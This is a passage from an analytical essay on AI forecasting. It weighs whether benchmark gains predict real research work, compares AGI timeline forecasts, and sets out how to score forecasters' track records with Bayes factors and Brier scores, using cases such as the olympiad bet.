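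The revenue result is harder for sceptics to dismiss. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel writes that models become more impressive at the pace people with short timelines predict, but more useful at the pace people with long timelines predict. Revenue grew 4.8-fold in a year, faster than even this optimistic group expected, which counts against his claim about usefulness. But customers also pay for AI that helps workers without replacing them, so fast revenue growth is compatible with both short and long timelines.

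### One ability or several?

If benchmarks all measured roughly one ability, a correct forecast on a few of them would support forecasts for others, including those that imitate paid work. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) tested whether they do, using a July 2026 leaderboard of 421 model configurations (each a model at a particular reasoning setting) and twelve benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks were "economic", meaning that they imitate professional work or tasks with many steps. Zhu fixed the hypotheses and pass thresholds before running the analysis.

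One common factor accounted for 74.5% of the variation that the benchmarks shared, and the economic benchmarks did not form a factor of their own, which suggests a single general ability. But when Zhu left out one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the rest, three factors did slightly better than one. They reduced squared error by 0.037, on a scale where a benchmark's total variance is about 1. Three factors did better with linear methods, which fitted best, but worse with methods based on decision trees. The prediction test used only the 96 configurations that had scores on all twelve benchmarks.

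A model's release date explained about half of the variation in the general factor. Removing the effect of date lowered the factor's share by 14.9 points. Zhu had required a drop of at least 15 points and therefore counted the test as failed.

On this evidence, someone who correctly forecasts ordinary benchmarks will probably forecast economic ones reasonably well too. Correct forecasts of ordinary benchmarks therefore support a forecast of GDPval, a benchmark of professional tasks, much more than a forecast of what AI will do in an office. Zhu's data contain only benchmark scores, so a weakness that all twelve benchmarks share, such as their clear instructions, would not show up as a separate factor.

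### Tasks that need judgement

AI companies train models heavily with reinforcement learning, which works best when a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. It is not well suited to choosing a research direction, because it may take months to learn whether the choice was good. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, so another accurate benchmark forecast would not count against their view.

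METR added some open-ended tasks to its November 2026 tests. Its staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Newsroom America, summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while models a year earlier were clearly below it. Both findings can be true if a design can meet METR's minimum standard without being useful.

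These results show a gap between the two kinds of task, but METR would need to measure both on a common scale for several years to show that the gap is growing. Matt Putz, a METR researcher, expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish. Two grades a year apart are weak evidence for any growth rate, but they are some evidence that judgement is still improving.

People who expect the gains to carry over can cite evidence from a research task. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), two researchers randomly gave participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and asked them to make a training script run faster. Participants with Fable 5 got as far in about 4.4 hours of their own working time as those with Opus 4.6 did in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Random assignment makes this better evidence of cause and effect than a comparison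 of companies before and after a release. But a script's speed is easy to measure, so the pilot shows that the newer model helped people more with a checkable research task and leaves judgement mostly untested.

OpenAI's interviews with its researchers bear more directly on judgement. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that the researchers criticised the agents' research judgement and credited people with the ideas sampled from work on GPT-6 Astra. For the later GPT-6.2 Astra, they said OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped produce key insights about the first stage of training. If AI contributed little to the research ideas behind one model and something important to those behind the next, that would support the case that gains carry over, but the evidence is only what OpenAI's own employees remember.

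### Work inside the companies

Companies can also record how often AI completes the work their employees give it. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had built an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The report also found that over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that succeeded, and that very little of the agents' output was high-level planning.

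OpenAI's November figures count only tasks that agents completed without help. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

METR's formula can convert these percentages into rough time horizons. The horizons in the table below come from using each band's geometric midpoint, 2.8 or 5.7 hours, as its task length and fitting METR's curve through the two points.

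| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied horizon at 50% success | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied horizon at 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

At 50% success, the horizon doubled about every five months, which is close to METR's original trend. At 80% success, it hardly grew. Someone could therefore cite the same four percentages as evidence of rapid progress or of near-stagnation. The 80% figures are less reliable because they come from extending the curve to tasks much shorter than any in the two bands. The fit can't test that extrapolation, since a curve with two parameters always fits two points exactly.

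In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) used 80% horizons to argue that influential forecasts are badly wrong. He converted models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into METR-style horizons and compared them with data on work inside OpenAI and Google. For the same models, the converted horizons were 33 times as long as those from OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as those from Google's. The ratios for the original AI 2027 scenario were 111 and 114. For the best model available on September 1, the conversion gave 26.7 hours, which was 133 times Naam's central estimate for OpenAI (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the one for Google (about 9 minutes).

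Part of this gap comes from using an 80% success rate. GPT-6 Astra's reported 50% horizon of about 40 hours is 18 times the 2.2 hours in the table, which is still a large gap but much smaller than 133 times. This comparison assumes that OpenAI's researchers were mostly using that model. The 80% horizon is so short because success on OpenAI's tasks falls only slowly as the tasks get longer, which suggests that much of their difficulty for AI has little to do with length.

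Naam answers three objections: that the Epoch index may be the wrong measure, that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies, and that some of the internal tasks may be impossible. The third can matter a lot, because a test suite normally contains tasks that somebody can solve, whereas a researcher may ask an agent to fix something that cannot be fixed or to make a bad idea work. If 30% of OpenAI's tasks in both bands were impossible, agents would have completed 66% and 50% of the possible ones, and the implied 80% horizon for October would rise from 16 minutes to about an hour and a quarter. That would explain a factor of almost five, but OpenAI's horizon would still be far below 26.7 hours.

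Other differences could raise or lower the company figures. Counting only unaided successes lowers them, since a person who steps in may just be clarifying a vague request. Researchers also choose what to delegate, and they probably hold back tasks they expect agents to fail, which raises the figures. OpenAI warned that changes in delegation could explain part of the improvement. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded on 79% of requests to monitor training runs for problems but on only 25% of requests to write code for running models. If these were the only two kinds of request, raising the share of monitoring from 30% to 50% would increase the overall success rate by about 11 percentage points even if the agents had not improved.

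Naam's comparison supports the claim that METR's horizons greatly overstate the length of the tasks that company researchers can hand over and expect to get back finished. A measurement error of a factor of 2.3, the size ErnestScribbler considered, would not change that. The claim that real-world progress is slow has weaker support, because it depends on the chosen success rate and on how the mix of tasks changed.

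### When an expert-level score is not enough

The forecaster in the opening example would have been right about RE-Bench, where AI had passed the human experts' score of 1 by the end of 2025. But nine months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 judged that the model was still "far from substituting for our research scientists and engineers". If the forecaster had assumed that a score of 1 was enough to automate research, that assumption would have been wrong even though the benchmark forecast was right.

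Epoch AI gives a plausible reason. RE-Bench tasks have quick feedback and few things happening at once, while real AI research can involve millions of lines of code. A forecaster could answer that the right threshold was a RE-Bench score of 1.5, or a score on some harder benchmark. But choosing a threshold after seeing where the old one failed is accommodation, so we should initially have little confidence in the new one.

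Even if AI could do most research tasks, the rest might limit the pace. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February, where leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under supervision. If that 26% took no time at all and everything else took as long as before, research would go

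1 ÷ (1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35

times as fast. The AI Futures Project's estimate of AI's effect at Anthropic in November was 1.7, so if both numbers are roughly right, AI must also be speeding up work that people still lead, or Claude's share must have grown a good deal since August.

Mowshowitz takes METR's study of Anthropic as evidence that gains will continue, because METR observed neither a bottleneck nor strongly diminishing returns. But a bottleneck can go unnoticed while the company's speed first doubles. If AI can never speed up 20% of the work, the overall speed-up cannot exceed five times. The company could still double its speed, and that 20% would then take up 40% of everyone's time. Detailed records might reveal this shift, but Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot check.

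### How far apart the dates are

In late November 2026, Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, put the chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50% and provisionally estimated it at 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). By "minimal AGI", Legg means an AI agent that can do the kinds of cognitive tasks that people typically can. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives much later dates from a panel that answered in April and May. Superforecasters are people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments.

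| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | A company would rather rely on AI alone than on the best human researchers without AI | probably 2027 |
| Legg, November 2026 | AI can do the cognitive tasks people typically can | 65% before 2028 |
| AI Digest's forecasters, around the start of 2025 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than workers | half expected it by 2030 |
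| Superforecasters, spring 2026 | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | median 2047, if it comes this century |
| Experts, spring 2026 | the same | median 2050, if it comes this century |

Legg's and the panel's forecasts are compatible because their milestones differ so much. An AI that could do what a typical person can might still be worse than a top lawyer or architect. The panel's milestone also covers every occupation, so it depends on the one where AI is weakest. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes current models as expert on many hard tasks but unable to do some that most people find simple. With abilities this uneven, AI could pass Legg's milestone years before the panel's, and a correct forecast of average benchmark scores would be better evidence about Legg's date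 than about the panel's.

Definitions probably do not explain the whole gap of about twenty years. The panel also answered before METR's assessment of Anthropic, and its members may have expected adoption or missing abilities to hold AI back for longer. Asking the same people for dates on both milestones would show how much of the disagreement is about definitions rather than AI.

### Results that would separate the views

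Another doubling of METR's time horizon would be only weak evidence that benchmark gains carry over to real-world tasks. If someone who expects them to carry over gives the doubling a 90% chance, and someone who expects a growing gap between the two gives it 80%, the doubling favours the first view by only 9 to 8.

A repeated test of judgement would provide stronger evidence. Suppose METR announced that at the end of 2027 its staff would rate 40 AI-designed evaluations, mixed with human ones so that nobody knew which were which. The person who expects gains to carry over might give a 75% chance that the staff find at least ten of the AI designs useful, and the person who expects a chasm might give 15%. Ten or more useful designs would then favour carry-over by 5 to 1, and fewer than ten would favour the chasm by 3.4 to 1.

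OpenAI could run a similar test on real work by giving each new model the same random sample of research tasks, including ones its researchers chose not to delegate. A rise in the success rate then couldn't come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate. Benchmark forecasts would deserve more weight in forecasts of AGI if success rose both on checkable tasks and on planning and choosing ideas, and less if it rose only on checkable tasks.

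Tests like these would not show whether some other bottleneck will limit progress. Finding that out would require a company to publish both how fast its models improve and how much of its research AI does. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028. If it succeeds and its models still improve only about twice as fast as they did before AI helped, AI's research skill was not the main constraint. If they improve five or ten times as fast, the view that other constraints would hold progress near its old pace will have failed a severe test.

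## How much should a forecaster's past successes count?

Readers who can't check a forecast of AGI themselves often judge it by who made it. Scott Alexander invited them to do so in *Introducing AI 2027*. Before describing the scenario, he recalled that Daniel Kokotajlo had published a five-year forecast of AI in 2021, wrote "He got it all right", and then listed several exceptions.

An accurate forecast can support a theory, the person who made the forecast, or both. If someone correctly predicts next year's time horizon by extending METR's trend line, the success supports the trend but gives little reason to trust the person's judgement, because anyone could have extended the line. If someone reaches the same answer by intuition, there is no stated theory to support, so readers can only become more confident in that person's judgement. On Barnes's account, a success also supports the beliefs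 behind the forecast, but readers need to know what those beliefs were.

Trust in a person can carry over to new subjects, which makes it valuable. It is also easy to earn by luck.

### A thousand forecasters

Suppose 1,000 people each make one bold forecast about AI, and each forecast has a 1% chance of being right by luck. About ten will be right, and each of those ten people can truthfully claim a striking success. If everyone makes 20 such forecasts, about 180 people will have at least one success, because 1 − 0.99²⁰ is about 18%.

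Now suppose that 20 of the 1,000 have real insight, which gives them a 50% chance of being right. If everyone makes one forecast, about ten of these skilled people will be right, and about ten of the other 980 will be right by luck. A successful forecaster picked at random therefore has roughly an even chance of being skilled, compared with 2% for someone picked from the whole group. If everyone makes a second forecast with the same chances, about five skilled people will be right twice, compared with an average of 0.1 lucky ones. Someone with two successes is therefore 98% likely to be skilled.

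That calculation assumes the two forecasts are independent. When AI is advancing quickly, a person who always predicts rapid progress will be right repeatedly, and those successes are closer to one piece of evidence than to several.

Selection also affects formal comparisons. *The copier line* compares market prices with 527 entries in ForecastBench, a benchmark that scores AI systems' forecasts. Of these entries, 437 did significantly worse than the market. Even if the other 90 were all exactly as good as the market, chance alone would make about two look significantly better and about two significantly worse.

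A full list of someone's forecasts, published before the outcomes, lets readers count the failures too. The list needs probabilities, because giving an event 30% is a very different forecast from giving it 95%. It also needs a scoring rule that the forecaster can't change later. The most common is the Brier score, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

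Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Suppose a forecaster gives three events probabilities of 80%, 30% and 10%, and the first and last happen. The score is

[(0.8 − 1)² + (0.3 − 0)² + (0.1 − 1)²] ÷ 3 = (0.04 + 0.09 + 0.81) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.31

This is worse than saying 50% each time, almost entirely because of the 10% forecast.

Ajeya Cotra's record for 2026 comes close to this standard. Besides the time-horizon forecast, Cotra published ten qualitative forecasts in January and gave each a probability of 80% or 20%. When the prediction that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal seemed to have failed, Cotra reviewed all ten in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). That case turned out to be more ambiguous than Cotra had assumed. If the probabilities were well calibrated, about eight of the ten forecasts should turn out the way Cotra considered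 more likely, for a Brier score of about 0.16. Ten out of ten would give a better score, 0.04, but would also suggest that Cotra had been too cautious.

### The olympiad forecasts

In November 2021 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who disagreed about how abruptly AI would advance, looked for something to bet on and settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students with six difficult problems. Christiano (2022) set out the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. The bet was on whether, in at least one year from 2022 to 2025, an AI built before the contest would be able to win gold under the contest's time limits. Christiano put the probability below 8% and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. Christiano invited Yudkowsky to name a higher figure, then treated Yudkowsky's forecast as exactly 16%.

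Christiano later clarified how he would settle it, in a comment reproduced on Mantic's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. He would require a credible public announcement that an AI built before July 15, 2025 had solved enough problems for gold, not counting partial credit. That month Google and OpenAI each announced a system that had solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. A reader of Christiano's original post reports that Christiano confirmed the result.

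The Bayes factor for Yudkowsky over Christiano is

0.16 ÷ 0.08 = 2

Now that an AI has won gold, someone who had trusted Christiano and Yudkowsky equally should put 67% on Yudkowsky's view. If no AI had won gold, the factor would have been 0.92 ÷ 0.84, or about 1.1 in Christiano's favour, and the same person would have moved only to 52% on Christiano's view. Christiano had worked out both figures in advance. He also thought a smaller update would be reasonable, because he and Yudkowsky had each spent only a few hours on the question.

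In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 superforecasters and experts on various risks forecast the same kind of event. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities the two groups put on gold by July 2025. The table compares these with the probabilities from Christiano, Yudkowsky and a commenter on Christiano's post.

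| Forecaster | Probability of gold | Bayes factor over Christiano | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.3% | 0.29 | 0.95 |
| Christiano | 8% | 1 | 0.85 |
| Experts | 8.6% | 1.1 | 0.84 |
| Yudkowsky | 16% | 2 | 0.71 |
| Commenter | 30% | 3.75 | 0.49 |

The comparison is approximate, since the tournament's question was worded differently and asked later in 2022. Yudkowsky gave the outcome seven times the probability that the superforecasters did, but the commenter's 30% was better still. The commenter said, when asked for the reasoning, that the number was mostly an intuition, so the best forecast in the table doesn't support any particular theory of AI.

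Christiano separately considered what a gold medal would show about AI. He wrote beforehand that it would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, which is also a Bayes factor of 2. But he thought it would reveal little about whether trends can be extrapolated, because this area had almost no trend, or about whether progress is smooth in crowded fields, because few people had invested in theorem proving.

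The medal also depended on which problems came up. According to Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025), the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than any AI had solved. Christiano had expected this sort of noise. He was more confident that AI would fail on the hardest problems than that it would miss gold, and had raised his probability of gold from 4% to 8% after seeing how easy some years' problems might be for a machine. Yudkowsky still earned the factor of 2, because both had agreed to forecast whether AI would win gold.

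### Forecasts with exact answers

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best scores on four benchmarks for each June from 2022 to 2025. Forecasters on the platform Hypermind gave full probability distributions. Steinhardt graded the forecasts himself, but against published scores, which left little room for opinion.

The forecasters did badly at first. On MATH, a set of competition problems, they expected a best score of 12.7% by June 30, 2022. The actual figure was 50.3%, from a result Google released that day. A forecast of no change from the 2021 score of about 7% would have missed by 43 points, only about six more than the forecasters did.

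Steinhardt then published his own forecasts for June 2023. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the best MATH score, 69.6%, fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and the best MMLU score, 86.4%, at the 66th. For MATH, a forecast of no change would have been 19 points too low, and one that repeated the previous year's gain would have been 94%, or 24 points too high. He ranked the crowd on Metaculus, a forecasting site, slightly ahead of himself, followed by the tournament's experts, its superforecasters, and the Hypermind forecasters. He based this ranking on only two questions, and had to estimate the tournament's accuracy from its 2024 forecasts.

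Steinhardt also graded his reasons, which few forecasters do. He had listed possible sources of improvement on MATH and estimated how many points each might add. Most did contribute, but he had forgotten that newer models would be trained on more data as well as being larger. When a forecast comes true for the reasons given in advance, that is evidence for those reasons as well as for the forecaster's judgment.

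The tournament provides a broader record, with 38 questions resolved so far. On four questions about AI, including the olympiad, experts gave the outcomes an average probability of 24.6% and superforecasters gave them 9.7%. Multiplying the four Bayes factors gives about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour. But the four questions are far from independent, since all depended on how quickly AI improved.

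The experts did worse on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts in both fields had expected faster progress than superforecasters did, which was right for AI but wrong for hydrogen. The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions, so a reader who saw only the AI questions would have overestimated the experts' overall advantage.

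Individual participants also failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but still no better than extending the trend.

### Forecasts that need a judge

Many well-known AI forecasts have no exact answer to check. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, makes about ten predictions each year and grades the previous year's. It counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among its 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025, a success rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for partial hits. Most of the predictions name an event or threshold and a deadline, and the authors publish a reason for every verdict. But they are grading their own predictions, and the success rate can depend heavily on how partial hits are counted. The 2025 predictions had two hits,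 five partial hits and three misses, which is a 20% success rate if partial hits get no credit and 45% if they get half.

If partial hits count as events that didn't happen, someone who said "no" to all 69 predictions would have been right 36 times, three more than the authors. They reply that most of their predictions are of unlikely events, so forecasting that nothing unusual will happen would score well without informing readers. That is a good defence if the events were unlikely. If informed people would have given each prediction a 20% chance, we should expect about 14 hits, and 33 is remarkable. At 50% each, we should expect 34 or 35. The authors didn't publish probabilities, so we can't tell which case applies or calculate a Brier score.

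*What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021) is harder to grade because it is a story. It describes each year from 2022 to 2026, and Kokotajlo said he fully expected the real world to diverge from it quickly. A reader later graded 35 of its claims about 2022 to 2024 in *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025). The yearly figures add up to 19 correct, 9 ambiguous or partly correct, and 7 wrong, although the published totals contain an addition error. The share of fully correct claims fell from 78% for 2022 to 44% for 2024. The grader spent about an hour on the verdicts, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several after showing them to Eli Lifland, Kokotajlo's co-author on AI 2027.

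One of the 35 claims was that "the hype is building", which would be hard to get wrong. Judges disagreed even about more specific claims. Kokotajlo had written that nobody would train substantially bigger models in 2024, and the grader listed this among the most impressive predictions. Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, suggested to him that it was a miss, since companies had trained some bigger models, and he agreed. Kokotajlo also conceded that he had basically missed on AI propaganda, but thought its effect might have been as large as he had predicted without anyone noticing. Similarly, AI 2027's time-horizon grade depended on which curve counted as the prediction.

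A simple extrapolation would have matched part of this record. The essay predicted that the largest training run of 2024 would use about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and one reader suggested comparing this with 3 × 10²⁵ for xAI's Grok-2. Multiplying GPT-3's 2020 training compute by four each year gives about 8 × 10²⁵, which is nearly as close, though Epoch AI measured that growth rate only later. Kokotajlo says he was extending trends from Cotra's work, so some of the credit should go to that work.

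But he could not have used a trend line to predict that by 2025 companies would care less about making models bigger and more about letting them run longer before answering, so that prediction is better evidence of his judgement. He told Collier that at each stage he had asked what the obvious next step was, and that he had been somewhat lucky with the exact years. Few people write forecasts this detailed, so his success is less likely to be luck than that of the best of 1,000 forecasters.

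The reviews of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* show how much a score depends on which claims the grader chooses. For *How did Leopold do?*, Harris (2026) had Anthropic's Claude assess the main predictions and Google's Gemini criticise the results. The review found investment and algorithmic efficiency ahead of the predictions, benchmark scores roughly in line with them, and AI revenue behind, at most $60 billion a year instead of the predicted $100 billion. It also found that Aschenbrenner had not foreseen the success of open-source models. After a reader objected that the review had neglected competition between the United States and China, a central part of the essay, Harris added a section on it.

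*Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026) counts eight of Aschenbrenner's predictions as confirmed and eight as false. The confirmed ones concerned technology and infrastructure, such as electricity becoming the main constraint on building data centres. The false ones included a voluntary merger of AI companies and trillions of dollars from Congress. Saying "no" to all 16 would also have scored eight. Aschenbrenner would seem nearly always right or nearly always wrong depending on whether someone graded only the technology or only the politics. He forecast effective compute by simple extrapolation, so anyone who did the same would have scored exactly as well on that prediction.

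The State of AI Report's record is also uneven. With half credit for partial hits, its predictions about industry scored 75%, those about geopolitics and investment scored 38%, and its six policy predictions scored 67%. The samples are small, but they are a reason to give Aschenbrenner's record more weight when he forecasts technology than when he forecasts what governments will do.

### From next year to the distant future

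Skill at one-year questions may not carry over to questions about AGI. In the tournament, participants' short-run accuracy barely correlated with their views on long-term risks, so counting only the most accurate people would not have favoured either side. The AI Digest survey found a similarly weak link between accuracy and whether people expected high-level machine intelligence early or late.

Sempere, in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, suggests why skill at short-term forecasting might not transfer to long-term questions. Forecasters learn from quick feedback, which questions about distant decades don't give them. They may also pick up habits that work over one year but fail over twenty years, such as expecting things to change more slowly than people think. Good short-term forecasters also disagree. Sempere's own group, Samotsvety, expected more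 transformative change from AI than the tournament's superforecasters did.

Forecasting no change does well until a rare change arrives. Sempere's example is a pandemic with a 2% chance of starting each year. Suppose one person says 2% every year and another says 0.1%. After 49 years without a pandemic, the record favours the second person by

0.999⁴⁹ ÷ 0.98⁴⁹ ≈ 2.6

If a pandemic starts in year 50, the person who said 2% gave it 20 times the probability the other did, and the whole record then favours that person by nearly 8 to 1. Yet their average Brier scores would barely differ, at 0.0196 and 0.0200 respectively. An average Brier score is therefore a poor guide to who understands rare events such as the arrival of AGI.

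There is some evidence of long-range skill. Sempere cites a study in which experts forecast slow-moving political changes 25 years ahead and got a Brier score of 0.07. But that score can be easy to get when change is rare. If 7.6% of the possible changes happened, someone who gave each a 7.6% chance would also score 0.07.

Collier asked Kokotajlo how much the success of his 2021 essay should increase confidence in AI 2027. He answered, "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either." He said AI 2027 looked fewer years ahead but covered more technological transitions, including an intelligence explosion. The 2021 essay correctly anticipated the step from chatbots to agents. That is some evidence that he can predict how a technology will develop, but none of the essay's graded claims concerned AI that improves itself.

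Sempere still defends using short-term records, because the alternatives may be worse. Pundits often make no forecasts that anyone can score, and people who write scenarios may have no way of noticing that all their scenarios are wrong. He calls weighting long-term forecasts by short-term accuracy a "Faustian bargain", but says a person might reasonably accept it if their other methods are bad enough.

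An invented example shows how much such a record might be worth. One forecaster gives AGI by 2030 a 70% chance and another gives it 10%. A reader who trusts them equally would say 40%. Suppose the first has a much better record on one-year questions, which favours that person's judgement by 10 to 1. If the skill fully carries over to AGI, the reader should move to 65%. If the reader thinks there is only a 25% chance that it carries over at all, the answer is

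0.25 × 65% + 0.75 × 40% ≈ 46%
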